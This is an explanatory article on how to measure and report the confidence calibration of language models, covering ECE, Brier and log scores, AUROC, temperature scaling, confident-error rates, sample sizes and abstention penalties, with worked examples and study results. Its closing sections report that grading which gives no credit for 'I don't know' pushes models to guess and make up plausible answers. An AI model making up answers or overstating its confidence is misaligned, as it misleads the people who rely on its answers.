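A tiny change in confidence values can cause a large change in ECE, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* shows with a two-case example. Applied to diagnosis, a model that states 50% confidence in one correct and one wrong diagnosis has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 51% for the correct one and 49% for the wrong one, its confidence is slightly more useful, but ECE calculated without bins jumps to 0.49. Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values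 and uses the data to choose how wide a range to average over. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes smooth ECE as more precise than ordinary ECE but subject to the same major drawbacks.

Chance also raises ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that stated the confidences in the table would still have an average ECE of about 0.045 on 100 cases, because chance leaves a gap between confidence and accuracy in most groups and the formula counts every gap as positive. An ECE of 0.05 from a test this small is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

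ECE's most serious weakness is that a constant confidence of 73% would score a perfect zero here, despite having no discrimination. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that anyone can produce this result by replacing every confidence value with the model's average accuracy.

One confidence measure can have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers on 842 trivia and mathematics questions, using small versions of Qwen2.5 that got 28% of the questions right. With 15 bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and agreement had an ECE of 0.070. But after rescaling, stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy and never rose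 above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

Training a model to be calibrated can have the same result. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. It had mostly moved its answers among a few high confidence values.

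### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins, because it compares each confidence value with its own outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible score. A correct diagnosis at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The three groups add 8.25, 9.375 and 2.325, a total of 19.95. Dividing by the 100 diagnoses gives a Brier score of 0.1995, or about 0.20.

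The squaring matters. Suppose the score were simply the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, with higher being better. A model that is right 85% of the time would average 0.745 by stating 85% and 0.85 by stating 100%, so exaggeration would pay. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls such a score improper. Under a proper score, a forecaster can do no better on average than to state the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that any other statement does worse. If the true share of correct answers is p, stating c has an average cost of

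(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

For the 60 diagnoses stated at 95% confidence, of which 85% were correct, the Brier score is 0.10² + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1375. Stating 85% would have reduced it to 0.1275, the minimum for that group if every diagnosis is given the same confidence.

Applied to a whole test, the same algebra splits the Brier score into three parts, as Ghosh and colleagues do in their study:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

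Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the 100 diagnoses,

0.0270 − 0.0246 + 0.1971 = 0.1995

A model that always stated 73% would have a reliability and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score would equal the uncertainty term, 0.1971. That is slightly better than the actual model's 0.1995. The actual model's confidence contains some information about which diagnoses are right, but its over-confidence raises the score slightly more than that information lowers it. Because the constant forecast scores better despite having no discrimination, the Brier score alone is a poor guide to which model a clinician should want.

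In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, sampling agreement had a worse ECE than stated confidence but a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The Brier score was better because resolution was twice as high (0.064 against 0.032), which outweighed a reliability term that was worse by less than 0.01.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between models or tests with different accuracies. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time has a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A second model, on a harder test, is right half the time. It assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 10% to the rest, and is calibrated at both levels. Its Brier score is 0.09, nearly twice as high, although most of its errors are among its low-confidence answers. It is fairer to compare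 each score with a baseline of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The first model's score equals its baseline of 0.0475, while the second's is far below its baseline of 0.25.

Some papers nevertheless treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank the stated confidence of 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first with a score of 0.103. The most accurate model did not come first, even though the score rewards accuracy. The ranking does not show how much of any model's score comes from calibration.

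### The logarithmic score

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits the logarithmic score to Good, who proposed it in 1952. It uses only the probability given to what happened, which is cᵢ for a correct answer and 1 − cᵢ for a wrong one:

log score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

With the minus sign, a lower log score is better. Machine-learning papers usually call this score log loss or negative log-likelihood. The 100 diagnoses have a log score of 0.61, which is worse than the 0.58 obtained by assigning every diagnosis a probability of 73%.

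Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it treats a confident error very differently:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

A model that is 100% confident assigns zero probability to being wrong, and the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. If one of the nine errors made at 95% confidence had been made at 100%, the Brier score would have risen from 0.1995 to 0.2005, but the log score would have been infinite regardless of the other 99 diagnoses.

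The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns 100% to a wrong diagnosis. This is reasonable if 100% is taken literally, because someone that certain would accept any bet on the diagnosis and never order another test. But many models routinely write 100, and one such error makes a model's average penalty infinite, so the average can't be used to compare models. Evaluators therefore limit how close a probability can be to 0 or 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999, which makes the largest penalty 13.8. One error with that penalty adds 0.14 to the average of 100 cases. A different limit would add a different amount, so evaluators need to report the limit they used.

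*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the log score is no longer proper when the probability of the actual outcome is given a floor of 0.001. Suppose an answer has a 99.95% chance of being correct. If it is wrong, the penalty is 6.91 whether the stated probability was 99.95% or 100%. If it is correct, 100% scores better, so overstating confidence improves the expected score.

The log score also penalises over-confidence more than under-confidence of the same size. If a model is right 85% of the time, its average Brier penalty is 0.1375 whether it states 95% or 75% confidence. Its average log penalty is 0.49 if it states 95% and 0.45 if it states 75%, compared with a minimum of 0.42 if it states 85%. The excess over the minimum is more than twice as large for over-confidence. This is a reason to prefer the log score when over-confidence is the main concern and the model never states 0% or 100%. Otherwise,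 the Brier score is safer.

### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, the measure of discrimination, the evaluator pairs every correct answer with every wrong one. As *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, ties count half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

Pairing each of the 73 correct diagnoses with each of the 27 wrong ones gives 1,971 pairs. The correct diagnosis has the higher confidence in 918 pairs that match the 51 correct diagnoses at 95% with the 18 wrong ones at lower levels, and in 45 pairs that match the 15 correct ones at 75% with the three wrong ones at 55%. Another 705 pairs are ties, which count as half, and in the remaining 303 the wrong diagnosis has the higher confidence. AUROC is therefore (963 + 352.5)/1,971 = 0.67, better than guessing (0.5) but far from perfect (1).

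More than a third of the pairs are ties because the model uses only three confidence values. If a model outputs 100% confidence for nearly everything, as Gemma 4 did in Kumaran's study, most pairs are ties, which move its AUROC towards 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the model had stated 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.7% instead of 95%, 75% and 55%, its AUROC would still be 0.67, but its ECE would have risen from 0.15 to 0.27. AUROC therefore can't detect over-confidence, and a high value doesn't show that a stated confidence of 99% is trustworthy.

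AUROC also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.67 on 100 diagnoses, and the evaluator adds 100 easy ones that the model gets right with 99% confidence. AUROC rises to 0.86, although the model is no better at separating right from wrong answers on the original 100. A hospital that plans to use a model only on referred cases should therefore be wary of an AUROC from a test that includes routine ones.

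Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. This is true when a person reads the confidence percentage and acts on it. When a product uses confidence only to choose cases for review, how well it ranks the cases matters more, and a poor ranking is much harder to fix than poor calibration.

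### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common repair for confidence that is too high. The arithmetic is the same as for the sampling temperature in the previous section, but the evaluator applies it to the confidence after the model has answered, so the answers don't change. For a single confidence value c, the steps are:

z = ln(c / (1 − c))

new c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The first line converts the confidence to a logit, a scale on which 50% is 0 and 100% is infinite. The second divides the logit by a temperature T and converts the result back to a confidence. Any T above 1 moves the confidence towards 50%. The evaluator usually chooses the T that gives the lowest log score on cases with known outcomes.

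For the 100 diagnoses, the best T is about 1.9. It changes 95% to 82%, 75% to 64% and 55% to 53%:

| | Original | T = 1.9 | 73% for every diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 74% | 73% |
| Signed gap | 12 points | 1 point | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| Log score | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

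Temperature scaling halves the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the diagnoses in the same order, so a clinician who can check 30 of them would check the same 30 before and after scaling. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves order leaves AUROC unchanged.

When questions have more than two answer options, temperature scaling can change how they rank by confidence. The evaluator divides each option's logit by T and converts the results to probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 64% to its top option on one question and 12% to each of the other three. On another question, it gives 60% to the top option, 40% to the second and 0% to the other two. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 43% and 55%, so the second question now has the higher confidence. The top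 option on each question stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. It is harder to apply to the stated confidence of language models, because the logit of 100% is infinite and dividing it by a temperature leaves it infinite. An evaluator first has to lower such values to slightly below 100%. If nearly all the values are 100%, they will still be nearly all the same after this adjustment.

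A high temperature can also improve ECE without making the confidence much more useful. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that several methods ended up with temperatures mostly between 5 and 10, and that their ECE fell mainly because this lowered confidence on all questions. At T = 10, all three levels in the example would lie between 50% and 57%.

A single temperature can't correct the dip in the reliability diagram either. After scaling, the 75% group is still 14 points over-confident and the 55% group is 17 points under-confident. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises. The 75% group is less accurate than the 55% group, so isotonic regression would merge them and give all 40 diagnoses a confidence of 55%. The top group would get 85%. ECE would be zero, and AUROC would rise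 slightly to 0.68 because some pairs that were in the wrong order would become ties.

That zero isn't evidence of good calibration, because the method copied the new values from the same outcomes that ECE compares them with. Evaluators therefore have to fit any rescaling, including a temperature, on one set of cases and report the measures on another. A single temperature can't adapt to chance as closely as isotonic regression, but calibration still looks better than it should when measured on the cases used to fit it. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression cut a research assistant's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, but barely changed a measure of how well its confidence ranked errors, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better).

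The cases used to fit the temperature also have to resemble the cases on which people will use the model. When GPT-4o answered without multiple-choice options in Chhikara's study, its ECE was 0.07 on the easiest question set and 0.45 on the hardest. A temperature fitted to the easiest set would leave most of the over-confidence on the hardest.

### A recommendation from health care

The medical comparisons in the previous section did not include sampling agreement. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, June 2026) tested it by running four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's online quiz.

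They recommend combining agreement between runs with stated confidence. Each option's score is the share of runs that chose it multiplied by the average confidence stated in those runs, and the highest score is used as the confidence value. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 80% = 48%. About ten runs per case were enough for stable results. The stated confidence in the table comes from the first run.

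| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The combined score had the lower ECE in all four models. Some of that improvement is automatic, because all four models were over-confident and multiplying a confidence by a share below 1 always lowers it. Claude's ECE, for example, fell by almost half even though its AUROC fell slightly. Gemini's improvement is more convincing because its AUROC also rose, from near chance to 0.83. Most of that rise came from agreement, which had an AUROC of 0.79 by itself.

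Stating a model's average accuracy as the confidence for every case gives a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is never above 0.25. The combined score had a Brier score of 0.26 for Claude and 0.37 for GPT-4o, so this constant would have done better for both, although Claude's figure is too uncertain to be sure. GPT-5 (0.185) and Gemini (0.163) beat their constants of roughly 0.22 and 0.20.

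Han and colleagues devised the combined score after seeing these data, and they ask for validation on other cases before anyone uses it in clinics. They also warn that ECE with ten bins may be unstable on 94 cases, since some bins hold very few. They report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score together with confidence intervals, a good example for other studies, though they don't prescribe a standard set of measures.

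### Which measures to report together

An evaluator should report accuracy, the signed gap, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for the same answers. The signed gap shows whether the model is over-confident or under-confident overall, which ECE does not. AUROC shows whether the model gives higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, which even a well-calibrated model may fail to do. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for this reason. The Brier score should appear next to accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score the model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so that readers can see whether its actual confidence did better. The log score is a useful addition if the model never states 0% or 100%, or if the evaluator reports the limit used to clip those values.

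ECE and the Brier score treat the confidence value as a probability, which an entropy score is not, so only AUROC is meaningful for the entropy score before rescaling. Evaluators should therefore report results before and after any rescaling, and which cases they used to fit it. They should also report the bins and the exact prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100 and for one of five verbal labels, the two sets of confidence values barely correlated (0.13).

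Evaluations should also include a table of the number of cases and the share correct at each confidence level. The table takes a few lines, and readers can use it to recalculate most of the other figures and see which confidence levels the errors occur at. A separate rate of confident errors can cover the most dangerous errors.

Few developers publish calibration or discrimination results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They propose that every benchmark report a calibration score next to its main score. That score would probably be ECE, and a model could do well on it by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so benchmarks should report AUROC too.

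## Counting confident errors, and how many cases that takes

ECE and the Brier score are averages over all answers, so they can hide a small group of very confident mistakes. Many studies therefore count confident errors directly, but they divide the count by different totals and call each result over-confidence.

In the previous section's set of 100 invented diagnoses, 60 had a stated confidence of 95%, and nine of those were wrong. At a threshold of 90%, this gives three rates:

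| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 9/100 | 9% | How often does the model make a confident error? |
| Share of confident answers | 9/60 | 15% | How often is the model wrong when it states at least 90%? |
| Share of errors | 9/27 | 33% | How many errors does a clinician miss by checking only answers below 90%? |

The share of confident answers that are wrong is the figure to compare with the stated confidence. A calibrated model that states 95% confidence in each of 60 diagnoses would get about three wrong. It would get nine or more wrong by chance only about three times in 1,000, so nine errors are good evidence of over-confidence.

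Any of these rates can mislead when reported alone. Confident errors fall as a share of all answers whenever a model states high confidence less often, even if its confident answers are no more reliable. As a share of all errors, they can rise when a model improves. Suppose a new version corrects the 18 errors made at 75% and 55% confidence but still makes the other nine, which were made with high confidence. Its accuracy rises from 73% to 91%, but the share of its errors made with high confidence rises from 33% to 100%.

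*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports all three rates. In the study, models answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as high.

| | Grok | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Share of confident answers | 5.0% | 16.1% |
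| Share of critical errors | 100% (7 of 7) | 94% (106 of 113) |

The abstract gives only the bottom row, where Grok looks slightly worse, although it made far fewer confident errors. That row also counts only clinically significant misinformation, while the other two include answers that were merely incomplete. The top two rows are almost equal because nearly every answer had a confidence of 8 or more, so nearly every error counted as a confident one. A report that gives the share of errors above the threshold should therefore also give the share of correct answers above it, which is 70% (51 of 73) in the invented set.

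### The threshold

Changing the threshold changes all three rates, as the same 100 diagnoses show:

| Threshold | Confident errors | Share of all answers | Share of confident answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| 70% | 24 | 24% | 27% | 89% |
| 90% | 9 | 9% | 15% | 33% |
| 99% | 0 | 0% | no confident answers | 0% |

An audit from September 2026 shows the same effect in real data. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model from each of six companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The models searched the folder with tools, answered each question in three separate runs and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or above. The counts in the paper's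 appendix also give the other rates:

| | 80 or above | 90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 120 | 86 |
| Share of all 723 answers | 17% | 12% |
| Share of confident answers | 18% | 15% |
| Share of all 167 errors | 72% | 51% |

The threshold affects some models much more than others. Raising it from 80 to 90 reduces confident errors from 15 to 5 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, but only from 24 to 22 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-5.6 Sol states a confidence of 90 or more for nearly everything. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing these results could make the difference between the two models look small or large, so it is better to fix one threshold beforehand and show the results at several others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) recalculates its rate of dangerous over-confidence at six thresholds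 from 0.60 to 0.99.

Another 14 answers in the audit had no confidence value, and all 14 were wrong. Sánchez excluded them from the 72% figure. Including them as errors without high confidence would lower it to 66%.

The paper also reports a "confident-wrong rate", which counts every wrong answer that a model gave before its search budget ran out, whatever confidence the model stated. For Qwen3.8-Max this rate is 26%, but only 12% of its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80 or above.

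### The grader

The audit's automatic grader accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer, a listed variant, or a number close enough to the reference. It therefore rejected some correct answers written in another form, such as "$8.4M" where the reference was "$8.4 million". After a provisional automated review of the grades, the share of errors with a confidence of 80 or above fell from 72% to about 50%.

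Grading mistakes of this kind mostly inflate the number of confident errors, because a model that has found the right answer usually states high confidence in it. The fall from 72% to 50% in the share of wrong answers given with high confidence understates the effect. If the review only took answers off the list of wrong ones and added none, it must have removed at least 73 of the 120 confident errors for the share to reach 50%. That would leave at most 47, or less than 7% of all answers instead of 17%.

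The review also made mistakes. Sánchez checked 34 of the answers it had regraded from wrong to correct, without knowing which model wrote them, and rejected four of the changes. He concludes that confident errors remain common under every grading he tried, but that nobody should quote either percentage without saying which grading it came from.

A bad reference answer can also favour some models over others. For one question in the audit, the reference included a detail the question had not asked for. Twelve of 36 answers passed, all from the three models that happened to include it.

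Shin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, and radiologists reviewed its grades for 1,200 answers. Gemini had found critical errors in 17 of those answers. The radiologists agreed on three and rated 11 of the others fully accurate. If Gemini was equally unreliable on Grok's seven critical errors, only one or two of them were real. Gemini also gave full marks to two answers that the radiologists considered critical errors.

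Confident errors are usually few enough for a person to check all of them. But checking the answers the grader marked wrong can only lower the count, so the person also needs to check a sample of confident answers the grader marked correct.

### What 50 cases can show

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained small language models to write a diagnosis as a structured argument with a confidence of low, medium or high. They compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one trained in three stages and the other in a single stage on the same final arguments. Each version was run 250 times, five times on each of 50 cases. Their "overconfidence error" is the share of all runs that were wrong with high confidence.

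| | Single stage | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with high confidence | 67 | 43 |
| Accuracy of those runs | 35.2% | 82.2% |
| Confident errors, share of all runs | 17.4% | 3.1% |
| Confident errors, share of confident runs | 65% | 18% |
| Confident errors, share of wrong runs | 26% | 5% |

All three rates fall, so the improvement does not depend on which one is used. Some of the improvement comes from stating high confidence less often. If the 43 high-confidence runs had been only 35.2% accurate, the overconfidence error would still have fallen to 11%. The rest comes from higher accuracy in those runs. The language model that graded the diagnoses gave partial credit, so the 3.1% corresponds to roughly eight wrong runs.

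The five runs of a case are likely to repeat the same mistake. If they always agreed, the study would have only 50 independent results:

| | Reported rate | 95% interval, 250 independent results | 95% interval, 50 independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 17.4% | 13% to 23% | 9% to 30% |
| Three stages | 3.1% | 2% to 6% | 1% to 12% |

These intervals are approximate because of the partial credit. Even with 50 results, the 14-point difference between the versions has an interval of roughly 3 to 26 points, so the staged training probably did reduce confident errors. But 50 cases are too few to show that the remaining rate is close to 3%, so a hospital that would accept at most 5% can't rely on this result.

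### When a test finds no confident errors

A test with no confident errors puts an upper limit on their rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of 200 cases will contain none 37% of the time.

If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no confident error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

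(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 200 cases, the exact limit is 1.49% and the approximation gives 1.5%.

| Independent cases without a confident error | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

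To show with 95% confidence that the rate of confident errors is below 0.1%, the number of cases must be greater than ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the evaluator needs 2,995 cases without a confident error. If there is one confident error, the evaluator needs about 4,740 cases in total.

Doctors face the same problem with rare complications. In 1995, Eypasch and colleagues recommended that researchers report an upper limit for complications that have not yet occurred, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes.

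*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests for harmful outputs, and the arithmetic is the same for confident errors. A test that helps to distinguish between two error rates can be nearly useless when both rates are much lower. If a model's true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a test of 520 cases would find no errors 0.5% of the time at the higher rate and 7% of the time at the lower one, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, so getting one hardly helps to decide between them.

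Here, n is the denominator of the rate the evaluator wants to bound. If that rate is the share of confident answers that are wrong, n includes only confident answers. If a model states at least 90% confidence on 60% of its cases, the evaluator needs about 5,000 cases to get 3,000 confident answers.

Checks of a grader have the same limit. Sánchez sampled 25 answers that both the grader and the automated review had accepted, and confirmed all of them. By the formula above, up to 11% of such answers could still be wrong. Sánchez gives an upper bound of roughly 13%.

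### Which cases count as independent

The formula raises (1 − p) to the power of the number of cases, which is valid only if an error on one case doesn't make an error on another more likely. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 cases ten times each and finds no confident error in the 200 runs. If the model gives the same answer every time, as it nearly always does at a temperature of zero, nine of the ten runs on each case add no information. The upper limit is then 14%, calculated from 20 cases, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent cases would give.

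When the runs agree only partly, the usual correction is

effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. Zhan and colleagues had 250 runs with five per case. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 83 independent results, and a correlation of 1 would make them worth 50. If a test finds no confident errors, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation between them, so the safe choice is to use the number of cases as n.

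If the model made errors on the test, the evaluator can resample whole cases instead of estimating ρ. To get intervals for differences in accuracy, Sánchez repeatedly drew 41 questions at random from the original 41, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of a question together. The spread of the results over 20,000 draws gave the interval. This method fails when the model made no errors, because every draw also has none and the interval is zero to zero.

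Different questions about the same case are not independent either. Shin and colleagues collected 12,000 answers from only 200 radiology reports, and they warn against treating the answers as 12,000 clinical cases. Testing more models on the same questions doesn't solve this, because models tend to fail on the same ones, as Sánchez found with six models.

A model's errors on different patients with the same disease can share a cause. If the model has learned something false about that disease, it may fail on most patients who have it and on few others. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a small pilot in which GPT-4.1 nano chose between two diagnoses. When the evidence moderately favoured one diagnosis but included conflicting information, the model was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. When the evidence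 favoured the other diagnosis under the same conditions, it was right every time. Nine trials are very few, but a test that included only cases favouring the second diagnosis would have missed the problem.

If all 200 patients in a test have pneumonia and the model makes no confident errors, the 1.5% limit applies only to similar pneumonia patients. A test with ten patients for each of 20 diseases covers more, but it samples only 20 diseases. Even if the diseases were chosen at random and ten patients were always enough to expose a false belief, the model could make no confident errors in the test and still have false beliefs about up to 14% of diseases. Similarly, 200 alarms from one storm on one power line are closer to a single case than to 200.

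When confident errors are rare, testing new cases is therefore a better use of the budget than repeating runs on the same cases, unless the evaluator needs the repeated runs to calculate sampling agreement.

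## Setting the costs of wrong answers and abstentions

Whether a model should answer or pass a case to a person depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, so somebody has to assign a number to each. A count of confident errors is not enough to make this decision.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points (the penalty) and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

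p − (1 − p)λ

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 4 gives 80% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. An evaluator who starts from a threshold t can calculate the penalty as λ = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 95% needs a penalty of 19.

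The rule is much older than language models. Chow described an optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with rejection based on cost-sensitive classification* (2021) cites Chow for the cost-based version, in which rejecting a case costs less than misclassifying it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below d. This is the same rule with d = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.1.

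In the invented set of 100 diagnoses, 51 of the 60 at 95% confidence were correct, 15 of the 30 at 75%, and 7 of the 10 at 55%. The last column of the table shows the score if the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 60 at 95% | Follow stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73 | 51 | 73 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 42 | 46 |
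| 2 | 67% | 19 | 33 | 18 |
| 4 | 80% | −35 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 90% | −170 | −30 | −30 |

With a penalty of 4, answering only the cases with 95% stated confidence earns 51 − 9 × 4 = 15 points, while answering everything loses 35. With a penalty of 9, the model still answers those cases because its stated confidence is above the 90% threshold, but its true accuracy is only 85%, so it loses 30 points. Abstaining on every case would have lost none.

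Over-confidence lowers the score only when the threshold lies between the true accuracy and the stated confidence. For the 95% group, whose true accuracy is 85%, this happens at penalties between about 5.7 and 19. At a penalty of 4, the group's 10-point over-confidence doesn't affect the score, because both figures are above the 80% threshold. At a penalty of 2, the loss comes from the 75% group, whose stated confidence is above the 67% threshold although only half its diagnoses are right.

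In the earlier example, temperature scaling lowered confidence from 95% to 82% and from 75% to 64%. These lower values would fix the problem at penalties of 2 and 9. At a penalty of 2, the model would answer only the 60 most confident cases and score 33 points instead of 18. At a penalty of 9, it would abstain on all 100. At a penalty of 4, it would answer the same 60 cases as before scaling.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

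Most benchmarks implicitly set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, so it scores the same as an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models keep making up plausible answers. If one model abstains whenever it is unsure and an otherwise identical model guesses instead, the second model scores higher because some of its guesses are right, but it also gives users more false answers.

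"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof, which the paper calls trivial, is that at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper checked, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a 10-point rubric, which may rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

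*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that a training reward based only on whether the answer is correct does not penalise guessing and often makes calibration worse. The paper proposes adding a Brier score to the reward.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding instructions to each evaluation question that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that state the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (Their paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They want these instructions in the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because a few extra tests for made-up answers would not outweigh all the others. Some national exams, such as India's JEE, similarly tell students the penalty in advance.

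The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

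| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raises every model's score.

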